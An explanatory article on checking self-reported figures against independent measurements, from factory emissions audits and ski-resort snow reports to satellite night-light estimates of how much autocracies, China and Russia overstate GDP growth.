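# Independent physical measurement as a check on self-reported performance figures

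## How an independent measurement checks a reported figure

Much of what the public knows about the performance of governments and companies comes from self-reported figures, which are produced by the party whose performance they describe. A state publishes its own growth rate, an oil company adds up the methane leaking from its own wells, and a carmaker prepares the car that goes through the official exhaust test. An independent measurement is a second measurement of the same quantity, with an instrument, calibration and errors that do not depend on the reporting party or its reports. The main examples are satellite images of lights at night, satellites that detect methane, and gas analysers carried on cars in traffic.

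The way a figure is used can give people a reason to misstate it. If an emissions figure determines a fine, a factory manager can avoid the fine by cutting emissions or by reporting a lower figure, and misreporting is usually cheaper. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated this as a general law: the more weight decision-makers put on an indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

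A second source of information weakens the temptation to misreport. *Tax Gap* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites the tax authority's estimate that Americans misreport about 1 per cent of their income where employers and other third parties report most of it separately, and about 55 per cent where there is little or no such reporting, as with the self-employed. Some of that difference may come from the kind of income, since a plumber's takings are harder to add up than a salary.

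Sometimes an outsider can supply the second source. Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, compared the fresh snow that ski resorts reported over four seasons with government figures, some from nearby weather stations and some from a National Weather Service model that uses satellite, ground and airborne data. The resorts reported 12 to 23 per cent more snow than the government figures. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Forensic Economics*, surveyed similar investigations, on subjects from teachers who cheat on exams to road builders who skimp on materials. A Dartmouth summary of the survey lists comparing two sources that ought to agree as one of the field's strategies.

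### The two-measurement model

Write T for the true quantity, R for the reported figure and M for the independent measurement. The report is

R = T + b + e

where b is the bias, the systematic part of the misstatement, and e is random error, such as slips and rounding that push the figure up as often as down. The measurement is

M = T + u

where u is the instrument's error. Nobody observes T, but subtraction removes it:

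R − M = b + e − u

Subtracting the measured figure from the reported one cancels the true value but keeps the bias, b. The gap is a good estimate of b only if u averages zero and is unrelated to b and e. If u averages −20, an honest reporter seems to overstate by 20. If u rises and falls with e, the two errors cancel, and the figures are closer to each other than either is to the truth. If u moves with b, the gap shrinks. For example, if the instrument's error includes half the reporter's bias, the gap shows only the other half.

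Kroc and Zumbo (2019), in *Calibration of Measurements*, pointed out that the classical treatment of measurement error requires errors to average zero at every true value, which is stricter than averaging zero overall. A sensor that reads small leaks too high and large leaks too low can have an average error of zero across a region and still give a misleading figure for each leak.

Economists use the same model for national income, with light at night as the second measurement. Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *Shining a Light on Purchasing Power Parities*, say their critical assumption is that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. They defend it on the grounds that the data are collected differently. Statisticians build GDP from business surveys, government accounts and price surveys, all of which involve asking people questions, while a satellite records light regardless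 of any country's statistical methods.

### A factory that emits 100 tonnes and reports 60

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant in a year and reports 60, so that b is −40. The random error in its bookkeeping has a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 5 tonnes. An inspector's instrument has an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 tonnes. Because the two errors are unrelated, the squares of their standard deviations add, so e − u has a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or about 11 tonnes. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest factory's report will differ from the measurement by more than 22 tonnes, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

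The inspector measures 104 tonnes. The gap between the reported figure and hers is 60 − 104 = −44 tonnes, and error alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand tries. Her best estimate of the bias is −44 tonnes, give or take 22. She cannot do better because she does not know that the true figure is 100.

With a cheaper instrument whose standard deviation is 30 tonnes, the threshold rises to about 60 tonnes, and the same gap is too small to prove anything. She can recover the precision by averaging nine readings, which cuts the typical error to a third if their errors are unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science* describes how the nineteenth-century economist William Jevons used this principle to measure changes in the value of gold. He averaged the prices of many goods, assuming that their local variations were independent and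 would cancel.

Repeating a measurement does not remove an error that every reading shares. If the true figure is 100 tonnes and the instrument reads 20 per cent low, a thousand readings will converge on 80 tonnes, and the gap between the measured and reported figures will show only half the bias in the report. Screening many factories also produces false alarms. Among a thousand honest factories, about 25 will seem to under-report by more than 22 tonnes by chance, so a single gap from a large survey calls for a second visit before any prosecution.

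### How calibration can make the gap vanish

An instrument puts out a voltage or a pixel's brightness, and someone has to work out how many tonnes each value represents. That work is calibration, which Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, described as establishing a reliable relation between an instrument's indications and features of the object. The safe way to calibrate is to release a weighed amount of gas, record the signal, and repeat with other amounts.

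Now suppose nobody can do that, and the inspector scales her instrument to match the reports of several hundred factories, all of which under-report by 40 per cent. Her raw signal rises in step with true emissions, so it fits the reports closely. But the fitted scale turns the signal from 100 true tonnes into a reading of 60. In the model, u is now −40, the same as b, and the gap is 60 − 60 = 0. The table compares three factories that each emit 100 tonnes and leaves out random error.

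| What the factory does | Report | Gap if calibrated on known amounts (reading 100) | Gap if calibrated on the reports (reading 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reports by 40%, like its neighbours | 60 | −40 | 0 |
| Reports honestly | 100 | 0 | +40 |
| Under-reports by 60% | 40 | −60 | −20 |

A lone honest factory now looks like the one with faulty books. The instrument can still show that one factory cheats more than its neighbours, but it can no longer measure the true level, and the close fit between signal and reports does not reveal this problem. Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin acknowledge a similar limit. Without further assumptions, they cannot recover the constant that converts income into light, so they can estimate only how much weight one income series deserves relative to another. If every country understated its income by the same proportion, their comparison would not detect it.

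Philosophers of science illustrate this problem with the thermometer. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated seems circular, because the thermometer already relies on mercury expanding. *Measurement in Science* describes a solution from Franklin and colleagues, which is to calibrate the mercury thermometer against one that works on a different principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer. For the inspector, the independent standard would be weighed gas, or anything else that does not come from the factories' reports.

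Calibration matters even more when no instrument can sense the quantity. There is no sensor for GDP, so economists use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it, such as light at night. The measurement becomes M = cT + u, where c is the amount of light that goes with a unit of output, and R − M can't be interpreted until someone has determined c. The proxy also has to respond to the right cause. Denny Borsboom, writing about psychological tests, required that the attribute exist and that variations in it cause the variations in the outcome of the measurement.

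### Four conditions for independence

The data from a single comparison cannot show whether u is unrelated to b and e. One has to look at how the measurement came about, and four questions cover most of it:

1. Who controls the instrument, and who pays the person reading it?
2. What did they calibrate it on: known quantities, or the reports it should be checking?
3. Does it share a source of error with the report?
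4. Can the checked party foresee the measurement, or avoid it?

Who controls a measurement matters even when the equipment is identical. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that the plant itself chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had an independent agency repeat the auditors' readings unannounced, at the same points in the plant and with the same technology. At plants under the ordinary system, the auditors reported 7 per cent of particulate matter readings above the legal limit, while the agency found 59 per cent above it. Ordinary variation in emissions between visits would not favour the auditors' clients so heavily. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors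 never took some of them.

The researchers also changed the arrangement at about half of the 473 plants, assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecking a fifth of their readings and, in the second year, tying their pay to accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

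Shared error is harder to spot because it can arise without any contact between the two parties. Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin give the example of the 2005 international price survey, which economists use to compare incomes between countries. In China, the survey covered prices only in urban centres. If city prices are higher than rural ones, and city output also gives off more light, then the balance between urban and rural areas affects the errors in both the income figure and the light measurement. Their main result held when they controlled for the urban share of the population, the make-up of the economy and the climate, but such controls address only the shared errors that researchers have thought of.

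Tax audits have a similar weakness, because examiners miss some under-reporting. Audits of a random sample of American returns found under-reporting by individuals that amounted to $145 billion a year in tax. The tax authority then compared examiners' results to estimate what the best of them would have found, and raised the figure to $278 billion. GAO noted that the adjustment would still miss anything that every examiner misses, and could overshoot if some examiners see violations where there are none. In a trial on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems from those the regular examiners did.

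The Gujarat auditors arranged their visits in advance. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could therefore switch on its pollution controls or reduce the load on its boiler for the day. The instrument would then give a correct reading for an unusual day, but that reading would not represent the rest of the year.

### Three causes of a gap

A gap between the reported and measured figures that is too large for error to explain does not prove that the party lied. The party may have falsified its figure, or it may have used a wrong method in good faith. The proxy may also have stopped tracking the quantity it stands for, in which case the reported figure can be correct despite the gap.

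Drift happens when something other than the target starts to move the proxy. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Berliant and Weiss, 2013) gives the price of electricity as an example. People use less light when electricity becomes more expensive, so a country can grow dimmer with no fall in output, and an observer who overlooked the price would suspect its statisticians of inventing growth. In a sample of 27 countries, lights alone accounted for 6 per cent of the differences in growth, while lights and electricity prices together accounted for 18 per cent. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that drift is a practical concern.

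Honest error can look just like fraud if it runs in one direction. A company that multiplies its number of valves by a leakage rate from an outdated handbook will under-report every year, and so will every competitor that uses the same handbook. GAO reports that the American tax authority lacks the data to separate wilful misreporting from mistakes. Audits found that about 65 per cent of sole proprietors under-reported their business income, by $13,500 on average, and 7.5 per cent over-reported it, by about $3,500. Hardly anyone overstates taxable income on purpose, so the over-reporters presumably made mistakes. If mistakes fell equally in both directions, they would explain only a small part of the under-reporting. Mistakes may be uneven, though, because it is easier to forget a payment than to record one that was never received.

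A gap between reported and measured figures is better evidence of falsification when it changes with the reward for falsifying. Ski resorts could honestly report more snow than the government model estimates, since they stand where snow falls most heavily. Zinman and Zitzewitz allowed for this by using the highest of the 25 model estimates around each mountain. They also found that resorts reported about 22 per cent more snow at weekends, when more skiers are free to choose where to go, while the model showed no significant difference, which location cannot explain. In Gujarat, auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the legal particulate limit and the limit itself, while the independent agency found 19 per cent in that range. If the plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the agency's readings would also have bunched just below the limit.

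Even with an independent measurement, it can be hard to tell a false figure from a bad method. Some resorts measure snow at several heights, and their marketing departments publish the result. A resort that gives the mid-mountain figure on weekdays and the summit figure on Saturdays publishes a real measurement every time. Zinman and Zitzewitz could establish that there was an excess in reported snow on weekends, but not whether it came from rounding up, invention or a choice among true readings.

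## Night lights and the growth figures of autocracies

Most governments gain from a high growth rate. In a democracy, an opposition party or a newspaper can challenge a statistics office that invents output, but in a dictatorship hardly anyone is free to do that. When the Soviet census of 1937 found fewer people than Stalin had claimed, he had census officials shot or sent to Siberia. Economists have long suspected autocracies of overstating their growth, but this was hard to test because, as Good Authority's *Dictators lie about economic growth* pointed out, the regimes compile the statistics themselves. Satellite images of light at night gave economists a way to test it.

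### How satellites record light at night

The longest record of night lights comes from the US Air Force's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose weather satellites have photographed clouds for pilots since the 1970s, using moonlight at night. The sensor amplifies faint light about a million times to make moonlit clouds visible, so it also picks up street lamps, gas flares and forest fires. At first the Air Force threw the images away at the end of each day. The digital archive that economists use begins in 1992.

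Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) turn the nightly images into one map per satellite per year. They drop nights with a bright moon, a late sunset, cloud or northern lights, and average the rest, which leaves about 39 nights for a typical spot. Each pixel covers a little under one square kilometre at the equator and has a whole-number value from 0 (dark) to 63. A country's light is the average value of its pixels. More than 99 per cent of pixels in Mozambique have a value of 0, compared with about 1 per cent in the Netherlands.

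DMSP readings stop at 63, so once a city centre reaches that value, more office towers don't raise it. This effect, called saturation, affects 1.6 per cent of Dutch pixels and almost none in poor countries, so it is a minor fault for most autocracies. A bigger problem is that the amplification changes over the lunar month to keep cloud tops equally bright, and the data don't record the setting. As Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson (2020) note in *Night Lights in Economics*, a DMSP reading of 30, unlike a temperature of 30 degrees Celsius, does not mean the same today as it did ten years ago. DMSP images are also blurred. *Night Lights in Economics* describes an experiment in which researchers lit a single point in a dark wilderness with sodium lamps, and it showed up in between four and ten pixels.

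A newer sensor, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), went into orbit in 2011 and has supplied night-light data since April 2012. It has on-board calibration and a steady resolution of about 750 metres, and its readings are not capped at 63. But it passes over at about 1.30 in the morning, after most shops have closed and the evening traffic has cleared. Economists were slow to adopt it. According to *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank paper that estimates how VIIRS light relates to GDP, economists started using data from the older DMSP sensor only after such an estimate was published for it.

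### From brightness to output

That estimate came from Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, the article Berliant and Weiss were commenting on when they brought up the price of electricity. Some of its evidence is visible to the naked eye. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's GDP grew by 119 per cent and its average pixel value by 72 per cent, while North Korea's pixel value fell by 7 per cent. In southern Madagascar, a truck stop called Ilakaka was dark in every image until 1998, when someone found sapphires nearby. It grew brighter for the next five years.

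The statistical part is the two-measurement model again, applied to growth rates and without the bias term:

R = T + e

L = cT + u

T is true growth, R is reported growth and L is the growth of light. The factor c is the percentage by which light grows when output grows by 1 per cent. The error u covers sensor faults and everything besides output that makes a country brighter or darker. For instance, a steelworks adds more light than a software firm that adds the same amount to GDP. Henderson and colleagues assumed that e and u are unrelated.

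To predict growth from light, they fitted a straight line to reported growth against light growth. In the model, the slope of that line is

slope = q / c

where q is the share of the variation in light growth that comes from true growth. The estimated slope was about 0.28, so 1 per cent more light goes with 0.28 per cent more reported GDP. This number is the night-lights elasticity of GDP. Henderson and colleagues put c at just over one. Taken together, the two estimates imply that q is roughly 0.3, which means that most of the movement in light has nothing to do with growth.

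A noisy measurement is still useful when the official figure is noisy too. For countries with very weak statistics, Henderson and colleagues recommended averaging reported growth and growth predicted from light, with about equal weight on each. The result differed from the official rate by up to three percentage points a year. Weil said in NASA's *Prosperity shining* (2012) that lights offer a different estimate rather than a better one. Gibson and colleagues cite a rival analysis by Chen and Nordhaus, who concluded that DMSP light adds information only in the countries with the worst statistics, which have under 9 per cent of the world's population.

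A careless statistics office adds random error to GDP, which scatters the points more widely but does not change the slope, because e appears only on the reported side and averages out along the line. But an office that multiplies every growth rate by 1.3 makes the line 1.3 times as steep.

### Why a plain comparison of regimes misleads

In *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, Magee and Doces (2015) tested whether dictatorships report more growth than democracies whose night lights grew equally fast. They estimated that dictatorships overstate annual growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points in the figures they send to the World Bank.

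Suppose, though, that a dictatorship really grows a percentage point faster each year because it builds dams and mines that give off little light. Its accurate GDP figure would exceed what its lights predict, and the test would wrongly count the difference as exaggeration. Luis Martinez, then an economist at the University of Chicago, designed his test with this problem in mind. He circulated the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, in 2017 and revised it in April 2018.

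His model starts by splitting true growth in two. Let A be a country's autocracy score, with 0 for the freest. Then

T = D + gA

where D is the growth the country would have had with free institutions and gA is the difference that autocracy makes, which may be negative. The two parts can shine differently:

L = cD + kgA + u

An honest office would publish G = T + e. The office in an autocracy may instead publish

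R = (1 + sA)G + fA

The aim is to find s, the proportional exaggeration per point of autocracy. The term f is a fixed amount that the office adds whatever the growth rate.

Nobody observes D, but the light equation can be solved for it: D = (L − kgA − u)/c. Putting this into G gives L/c + hA plus noise, where h = g(1 − k/c). Putting G into the equation for R then gives

R = (1/c)L + (s/c)(L × A) + (h + f)A + shA² + noise

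The product of light and autocracy has the coefficient s/c, and light alone has 1/c. Dividing the one by the other cancels c and leaves s, the rate of exaggeration. (Martinez also lets honest GDP capture only some fixed fraction of true growth. That fraction appears in both coefficients, so it cancels too.)

A plain comparison measures only the coefficient on A, which is h + f. Nobody can separate f, the dishonest part, from h, which reflects real differences in growth and lighting between autocracies and other countries. In Martinez's data this coefficient even has the wrong sign. At equal light, less free countries report lower GDP, which taken at face value would mean that autocracies understate it. Martinez attributes the conflict between his results and those of Magee and Doces to their comparing growth rates without removing each country's average.

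Suppose an honest autocracy has an economy that produces little light. Its reported growth exceeds what its lights predict by the same amount in good years and bad, so the line relating reported growth to growth in lights has the same slope. If another government multiplies its true growth by 1.3, it adds 0.3 points to a rate of 1 per cent and 3 points to a rate of 10 per cent. This makes the line steeper because the exaggeration increases with true growth.

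### The estimates of 2018 and 2022

For the 2018 version, Martinez deliberately reused Henderson and colleagues' data, so that nobody could accuse him of choosing convenient definitions. He had 179 countries from 1992 to 2008. For A he took the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, and shifted them to run from 0 to 6. The regression was

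ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + p·ln(light) + m·[ln(light) × A] + n·A + r·A² + error

Because GDP and light are both in logarithms, the coefficients relate percentage changes. The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as latitude or outdoor lighting habits. The year effect removes changes common to all countries, such as a world recession or a change of satellite. The remaining variation shows whether a country's GDP rises unusually fast when its light does, and whether that relationship depends on A.

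Martinez estimated p at 0.238 and m at 0.012, so the exaggeration per point is 0.012/0.238, or about 5 per cent. The table applies these two numbers to countries whose light has grown by 10 per cent.

| Autocracy score | Elasticity | Reported GDP growth | Relative to the freest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.238 | 2.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.274 | 2.7% | 1.15 |
| 6 | 0.310 | 3.1% | 1.30 |

The factor of 1.3 depends on the regime index and on how the scores are modelled. When Martinez replaced Freedom House's ratings with those of Polity IV, another index of regimes, it fell to 1.15. When he estimated each score separately instead of assuming equal steps between them, it was 1.39 for the least free countries, with a sharp jump at the very bottom of the scale. The line relating reported GDP to night lights became steeper within about five years after countries entered the "not free" group and lost that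 extra steepness within about three years after they left, a pattern that geography can't easily explain.

The final version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2022), concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by approximately 35 per cent. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the sample covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and still uses DMSP light data. The summary gives the example of a true growth rate of 2 per cent being reported as 2.7 per cent. The abstract of one working paper under the final title has "as much as 35%", which sounds like an upper limit, while the December 2021 version already has "approximately".

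In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that democracies were five of the twenty fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2013 according to official figures, and ten after the correction.

*Martinez (2022) - Dictator GDP Growth*, an automated reproduction posted online, translated the published code into another programming language and obtained 0.0216 for the key interaction term, matching the article's 0.022. That coefficient comes from the 2022 data and is not comparable with the 0.012 from 2018. The match confirms only the arithmetic, since the coefficient would be the same if the steeper line had a different cause.

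### Does the gap follow the motive?

The ski resorts revealed their exaggeration by reporting more snow at weekends. Martinez looked for similar patterns in GDP figures, and the 2018 version of the paper describes several.

Martinez's best evidence comes from the components of GDP. Statisticians add up household consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. Outsiders can check consumption against household surveys, and exports and imports against trading partners' records. The government is the main source for its own spending and for much of investment. Martinez ran his regression on each component and found the steeper line for autocracies in investment and government spending. He found no sign of it in consumption, exports or imports. He concluded that the exaggeration is in the component figures, since an official who simply raised the final total would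 have no reason to spare the components that outsiders can check.

Foreign aid can give governments a reason not to overstate their income. The World Bank gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries through its International Development Association, and a country starts to lose them when its national income per head passes a set threshold. A government below the threshold therefore puts its aid at risk if it overstates its income. Martinez followed 82 countries that were receiving this aid at the start of the period, 27 of which crossed the threshold. He found a relation between autocracy and elasticity only above the threshold. This is suggestive, but the income figures that determine when a country crosses are self-reported. A government that began to inflate its income for some unconnected reason would cross sooner than an honest one, which would produce much the same pattern in the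 data.

Governments should also be more tempted to overstate growth in bad years than in good ones. Martinez used a country's night lights to identify its bad years, since its reported GDP was in doubt. In those years the effect of autocracy on the elasticity of reported GDP to night lights was 80 per cent larger, a difference that chance would produce about one time in fifteen. In "not free" countries, the excess elasticity also grew by more than half in the year before a scheduled election.

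The International Monetary Fund (IMF) runs a voluntary code for official statistics, the Special Data Dissemination Standard, for countries that want to borrow on world markets. Among the 48 subscribers in the sample, Martinez found no overall link between autocracy and elasticity. Most of that is probably self-selection, because 33 of the 48 were free countries and a government with something to hide can decline to join. The excess elasticity in "not free" countries did fall after they subscribed, but only six subscribers were "not free", which is very few to base a policy on. Ordinary revision of the data did not change the estimate in World Bank releases from 2005 to 2017.

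The results for different kinds of dictatorship fit less well with the idea that less free governments exaggerate more. Civilian dictatorships had the highest elasticity of reported GDP to night lights, with an implied exaggeration of 23 per cent. Military and royal dictatorships had a significantly lower elasticity, although Freedom House rates them as less free. Martinez suggested that kings can buy loyalty with oil money and generals can use force, so neither needs flattering statistics as much. Oil revenue does average 18 per cent of GDP in the royal dictatorships, but the rest of the explanation is a guess.

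### Rival explanations

An innocent explanation requires each extra point of true growth to bring less extra light in an autocracy than it would in a democracy. It is not enough for autocracies to be darker, more rural or more dependent on oil, because h already includes any constant difference.

The make-up of the economy could explain the gap between light and reported growth. If autocracies grow mainly through farming, which needs few lamps, their light will lag behind their output. Martinez let the elasticity vary with the shares of agriculture, industry, services and natural resources. Agriculture's share affected the elasticity, but the effect of autocracy stayed the same.

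Electrification can bias the comparison in either direction. A regime that wires up villages quickly gets more light per unit of growth, which would hide exaggeration, while one that neglects them gets less and appears to exaggerate. The result held after controlling for the urban share of the population and access to electricity. Those controls measure who is connected to the grid, not the price of power, which Berliant and Weiss found to matter. A dictatorship that raised electricity prices as it grew could still appear to exaggerate when it had not.

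A defender of these governments would probably blame weak statistical offices. Part of this explanation can already be ruled out, because random error in GDP does not change the slope in the formula, and Henderson and colleagues found very similar slopes in countries with good and bad statistics. Martinez added a test on 117 developing countries for which the World Bank had recorded how often they take a census or update their price indices. In this smaller group the implied exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.18, with weaker statistical support, and controlling for the quality of the office barely changed it. Errors that consistently run in one direction could still explain the exaggeration. An office that honestly underestimates inflation will report part of every price rise as real growth, so if such offices are more common in autocracies, those countries could overstate growth without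 deliberate falsification.

The DMSP sensor can also miss growth. If a dictator spends heavily on a capital city whose pixels have already reached the maximum value of 63, the data won't show the extra light. Martinez allowed for the number of saturated pixels, the number of dark ones, latitude and an elasticity that changes from year to year, and got about the same answer each time. Blurring, another fault of the sensor, matters little here because it mostly moves light around within a country, but it matters a great deal in smaller areas. Gibson, Jiang and Zhang, in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?*, found that the estimated damage from typhoons to municipal economies in the Philippines was over 50 per cent higher with DMSP data than with VIIRS data.

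DMSP is weakest in comparisons over time, and Martinez's regression uses only such comparisons. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) built a series from 1992 to 2023 that corrects for saturation, for light spilling into neighbouring pixels and for the switch between sensors. In low-income settings, it predicts local development better than the raw data, particularly over time. Still, a sensor fault unrelated to politics would make every estimate less precise without making autocracies look worse.

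The slope could also be steeper in autocracies, without false reporting or faulty light data, if their true growth varies more. The slope is q/c, where q is the share of the movement in light that true growth accounts for. If c is one, which is close to Henderson and colleagues' estimate, q equals the elasticity, which is 0.238 in the freest countries and 0.310 in the least free. With the same noise in the light, true output in the least free countries would need to swing only about 20 per cent more widely than in the freest to produce that difference. This is easy to believe, because dictatorships have a reputation for both economic miracles and disasters. Noisier light in poor, dark countries would lower the slope, though nobody can be sure by how much.

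Splitting GDP into components helps test these other explanations. Wider swings, a miscalibrated sensor or expensive electricity would all alter the light, and the regression for each component uses the same light series as its explanatory variable. If one of these explained the steeper line, it should appear for consumption and exports as well as for investment. Martinez found it only for components whose figures the government supplies. The comparison is limited because the countries with component data gave a lower overall estimate of exaggeration, 21 per cent, with more uncertainty around it. Failing to find an effect in consumption is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

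The strongest innocent explanation is state-led growth. When an autocracy booms, its government may put the proceeds into roads, ministries and state firms, so that public investment grows faster than night-time light while consumption keeps pace with the light. Martinez addressed this by letting the elasticity vary with each component's share of GDP, and the 21 per cent estimate held up. But those shares, like many of his figures on industry and agriculture, come from the same national accounts that are under suspicion, so these controls can be no more reliable than the accounts themselves.

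Another objection is that the whole world should not share one baseline, because countries differ in cloud cover, lighting habits and much else. In *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting*, Chan, Frey and colleagues (2019) argued that each country should have its own elasticity. They warned that studies will find manipulation too readily if they use a common elasticity, as Magee and Doces did, or one that varies only by regime type, as Martinez did. Martinez had already tried country-specific elasticities in 2018, and the jump for the least free countries shrank by almost half, to a factor of 1.22. Chance would produce a result that large about one time in twelve. The direction of the finding holds under this stricter test, but its size is less certain than the single figure of 35 per cent suggests.

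### Overstatement in democracies

Martinez's method measures how much more autocracies exaggerate their growth than the freest countries do, because it uses the freest countries' reports to set the scale. This is a milder form of the calibration problem in the factory example. If the freest countries all overstated their growth by 5 per cent, the coefficients on light and on the product term would both rise by 5 per cent, and their ratio would not change. The least free countries would then be overstating their growth by a factor of about 1.37, but the method would still give 1.3.

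Chan and colleagues studied 132 countries, including democracies, between 1992 and 2008. They let the relation between light and GDP differ by country and treated growth that light could not account for as overstatement. An overstatement of 1 per cent was followed by a rise of about 0.5 per cent in the share of people who intended to vote for the government. They found this pattern only in democracies, and it was stronger in countries whose people trust one another more. They found no evidence that unpopularity led governments to inflate their figures.

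They interpret this as evidence that governments gain support by exaggerating growth. However, they measure overstatement as the part of reported growth that the lights don't predict, and with q at around 0.3, that part is large. A real boom in software or banking would raise GDP, add little light and make voters happier with the government, so these data could not distinguish it from successful exaggeration. Martinez's design removes steady differences of that kind and looks for a multiplier, but a study of when governments become popular has no such protection. Democracies may well exaggerate when an election is close, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that autocracies exaggerate.

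## What night lights show about China and Russia

Martinez's figure of 35 per cent is an average over many autocracies, so it doesn't show how much any single government exaggerates. Economists' estimates for China and Russia conflict. Using data from the same American satellites, some researchers have concluded that China overstates its growth and others that it may understate it. For wartime Russia, one estimate based on night lights shows the economy shrinking, while another study finds almost no change in the light.

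### Lights as a referee between Chinese indicators

In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that the country's economic statistics were "man-made". Li tracked the economy of Liaoning, the province he then ran, by looking at electricity production, rail freight and bank loans. Analysts averaged the growth of the three to create the Li Keqiang index. The index fell steeply in 2015, the year Chinese share prices crashed, but official growth slipped only from 7.2 to 6.8 per cent. According to a New York Fed blog post, sceptics often put the true rate below 5 per cent, or even below 3.

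Such estimates depend on how much weight the analyst gives each indicator. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to choose the weights. They could not estimate growth directly from the lights, because growth in China's total light was uncorrelated with official GDP growth between 2005 and 2013. In 2010, for example, the total jumped when a more sensitive satellite came into service. But a new satellite affects every province in the same year, so they compared provinces with one another.

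Their method extends the two-measurement model, in which light growth is L = cT + u. Let X, Y and Z be the growth of electricity, freight and loans, and suppose that the best prediction of true growth from the three is

T ≈ aX + bY + dZ

If the error in the light is unrelated to the errors in the indicators, the best prediction of light is the same formula multiplied by c:

L ≈ caX + cbY + cdZ

A regression of light on the three indicators therefore gives the right weights, each multiplied by c. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the unknown c, as in Martinez's method.

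Clark and colleagues ran this regression on 27 provinces and groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013. The coefficients were 0.153 for electricity, 0.035 for freight and 0.275 for loans. These are 33, 8 and 59 per cent of their sum, whereas each measure has a weight of one third in the Li Keqiang index.

The shares determine how to combine the indicators, but not how much GDP growth a one-point rise in the combined index represents. To set that scale, Clark and colleagues fitted a line between the index and China's official GDP growth up to 2012, then applied it to later years. They estimated growth of 8.2 per cent for the end of 2015, against an official rate of 6.6 per cent in the logarithmic units they use. Bank lending had kept growing at 12 or 13 per cent a year, and the collapse in freight hardly affected the index because freight has so little weight in it.

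| Indicators in the regression | Estimated growth, end of 2015 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Li Keqiang index, equal weights | 6.3% | none |
| GDP and the equal-weighted index | 5.9% | 5.6–6.4% |
| Electricity, freight and loans separately | 8.2% | 7.1–9.2% |
| The same three, and GDP | 7.2% | 6.7–9.2% |

None of these versions supports a collapse to 3 per cent. Estimated growth exceeds the official rate only when the three indicators have separate weights. A statistical test supports separate weights, but the result depends heavily on bank loans. Lending can grow even when output does not, for instance when banks lend failing firms the money to repay old debts. If such lending became more common after 2013, weights from earlier years would overstate growth in 2015.

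Loans might also track light closely because they pay for construction, which could give off more light than other work of the same value. Clark and colleagues checked this by adding the output of farming, industry and services to the regression, and the weight on loans stayed about the same. Electricity is a more obvious problem, since lamps run on it and errors in the electricity data may be related to errors in the light data. When they reduced the weight on electricity to allow for this, the weight on loans and the growth estimate both rose.

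### Why China's growth looks both too high and too low

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that Martinez's early results showed China, Russia and other authoritarian countries inflating their GDP figures by 15 to 30 per cent in a given year. His main regression applies the same correction to every government with China's political rating. Dividing China's official growth rate of 6.6 per cent by his later factor of 1.35 gives about 4.9 per cent, far below the 8.2 per cent that Clark and colleagues estimated. But Good Authority presented a comparison of individual countries in which China and Myanmar had the widest gaps between reported growth and the growth implied by their night lights, though China's gap had been considerably larger in the mid-1990s.

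Most of the conflict comes from the choice of scale. Martinez calibrated to the freest countries' reported growth, while Clark and colleagues calibrated to China's own. Suppose China has always multiplied its growth by 1.3. When true growth was 8 per cent, it reported 10.4, and a line fitted to those reports converts the index reading for 8 per cent into 10.4. If true growth then falls to 5 per cent, the line gives 6.5 per cent, which matches what the statistics office would publish but is also 30 per cent too high.

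This repeats the factory inspector's mistake of calibrating on the reports, though Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is an extra assumption. They can still test whether China exaggerated more after 2012 than before. They found that it did not, which is compatible with Martinez's multiplier.

Comparing provinces also cannot reveal an error in the national price index. Real GDP growth is growth in the money value of output minus the rise in prices. Clark and colleagues infer that Beijing more or less accepts the money values that provinces report, then applies one price index to the whole country. If that index understates inflation, reported real growth is too high in every province, and the year effects in the regression remove the error along with the effects of satellite changes. Much of the dispute over China's growth is about prices. Lombard Street Research, a private forecaster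 that used its own price index, put growth at 3 per cent in the third quarter of 2015, when the official rate was 6.9 per cent.

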